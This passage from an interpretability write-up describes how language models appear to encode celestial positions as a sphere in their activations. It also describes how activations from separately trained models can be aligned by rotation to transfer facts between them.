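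The researchers recorded the activation at the last token and reduced it to its largest principal components, often only eight. They fitted a linear map from these components to the object's position on a unit sphere, leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. In six of the seven models, the best layers reached an R² of 65% to 85% and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, random guessing would have a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

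Leaving out one object is a fairly easy test, because its neighbours remain in the fit. The Andromeda Galaxy, for example, lies in the constellation Andromeda. Leaving out a whole region of the sky, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with countries, would be a better test of the larger arrangement.

Two controls tested whether the activations formed a flat star chart or a map that included distance from Earth. Star charts give positions as declination, which corresponds to latitude, and right ascension, which corresponds to longitude. On a flat chart, objects on either side of the line where right ascension jumps from 360 degrees to 0 would be far apart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich divided the squared distances between activations into contributions from each coordinate, and the contribution from right ascension was zero or slightly negative. They also found no consistent relation between a star's distance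 from the centre of the sphere and its real distance from Earth. Distance from the centre did depend on the type of object, with constellations further out than stars.

The distances between activations are better evidence for a sphere than the fitted positions are. The linear map is fitted to points on a unit sphere, so it could make an ellipsoid look round. The analysis of distances is not fitted to a sphere, but it gives each axis its own weight, so it could not distinguish a sphere from an ellipsoid either.

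Word statistics could produce this sphere in the same way as the circle of months. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere. After the constant, the three harmonics that vary most slowly are the coordinates x, y and z, so these should appear as three strong principal components. In many of the models, the sky did mostly occupy the second to fourth components, while the first separated stars from constellations. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether co-occurrence explains their result.

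The prompts may also have contributed to the sphere. Each prompt ends just before the name of a neighbouring object, so two stars with the same neighbours should have similar activations simply because the model predicts similar next words. When the prompts were about other subjects, such as an object's age or discovery, the eight largest components contained almost no trace of the objects' positions in the sky.

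The models probably don't get exact coordinates from the sphere. When asked directly, the models that could reason before answering placed most of the stars and other objects within one degree of their true positions. One of these was gpt-oss-120b, the only model in which the researchers found hardly any sphere.

### Two reasons for points to lie on a sphere

Astronomers describe a star's position as a direction from Earth, and the set of all directions is a sphere. An accurate copy of star positions is therefore spherical even without repulsion in the network. Vectors of equal length also lie on a sphere, whatever they represent, and repulsion can spread them over it, as in the Thomson problem.

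These two causes produce different arrangements. On a sphere that copies the data, neighbouring points represent neighbouring things, and the spacing is as uneven as in the data. Charges that repel one another settle at nearly even distances, and any charge can take any position. The number of dimensions also differs. The sky sphere occupies about three dimensions of an activation space that has thousands. In a space that large, 188 vectors that only repelled one another would form a simplex with 188 corners, which does not resemble a globe.

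By each of these criteria, the sky sphere is a copy of the data. Both causes can still operate in one network, as in Gurnee and colleagues' simulation of character counts.

### Models that match after a rotation

If text determines the inner products between vectors, it also determines the vectors, apart from a rotation or reflection of the whole space. Two models trained separately on similar text should then match once we rotate or reflect one of them. If chance determined where each item goes, a rotation fitted to some items would fail on the rest. Consistent with this, the angles between classes in toy models agreed much better across training runs when the inputs were correlated.

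To find the rotation, researchers record both models' activations for the same n inputs as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. They then find the matrix R that preserves all lengths and angles and brings XR as close as possible to Y. The singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives R directly as UVᵀ.

In the simplest test, the models differ only in their random starting values. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine training runs of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model by applying a sparse autoencoder from one run to the activations of another. Without a rotation, the autoencoder explained between −2.11 and 0.75 of the variance, where a negative value is worse than always guessing the average. With a rotation, it explained between 0.85 and 0.99.

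Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used models with less in common, each trained on its own collection of text in a single language. For each pair of languages, they fitted rotations on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested them on about 1,000 others. After rotation, the nearest activation in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, up from 0.2% before. The models matched better when they had more training data and when their languages had similar grammar. These results suggest that much of the arrangement comes from what texts in different languages share.

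Zhou and colleagues also inserted rotated activations from the English model into models of five other languages, to change which country a sentence about capitals referred to. The score of the inserted country's capital rose in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% when the activation came from the same model. This measure is lenient, because any rise counts, and random activations raised the score about half the time.

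In November 2026, a Stanford group applied a stricter test to larger models. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They gave one model a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is". They then took another model's activation at "France", rotated it, multiplied it by a single scale factor, and used it to replace the first model's activation at "Germany". They counted the swap as a success only if the first model then answered "Paris".

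The median success rate was 41%. It was 55% when the researchers used the model's own activation for "France", and at most 2.2% for controls such as random rotations. The controls matter because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million adjustable numbers, so a good fit to the training facts would be weak evidence. Cheng and colleagues tested the rotations on subjects not used for fitting.

Rotating from one model's space to another's through a third model's space also kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy. Using only 256 principal components per model kept 74%, so a small part of the space contains much of what the models share.

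The success of rotations is informative because models could also differ by stretching. Stretching a model's activation space and adjusting the later weights leaves its output unchanged, but a rotation alone could not align two models whose spaces were stretched differently. Ordinary linear regression allows stretching, yet it did significantly better than the rotation in only one of the 20 pairs and worse in 11. This does not prove that the true relation is a rotation, because regression has more freedom to overfit fewer than 5,000 training facts. A rescaled version of the regression did better than the rotation in four pairs and worse in three.

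Even a model's own activation failed to change the answer in almost half of the cases, possibly because information about "Germany" had already reached later tokens in the layers below the swap. The gap between 41% and 55% could come from real differences between the models or from errors in the fitted rotation. These tests covered only facts that both models could already recall. In a separate test, rotated activations recovered 18% of the facts that the receiving model stored but failed to recall.

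The cause of the agreement is also uncertain. The 12 models probably learned from overlapping web text and have similar architectures, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the text and how much from the architecture. The agreement is evidence that the positions are not due to chance, but it does not rule out repulsion, which could act the same way in every model once the data have determined which items are neighbours.

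A rotation also preserves any arrangement of points, regular or not, so the transfer of facts does not show that models share circles or spheres. To test whether they do, researchers could fit a rotation on unrelated words and check whether it maps one model's points for months or stars onto the matching points in another.
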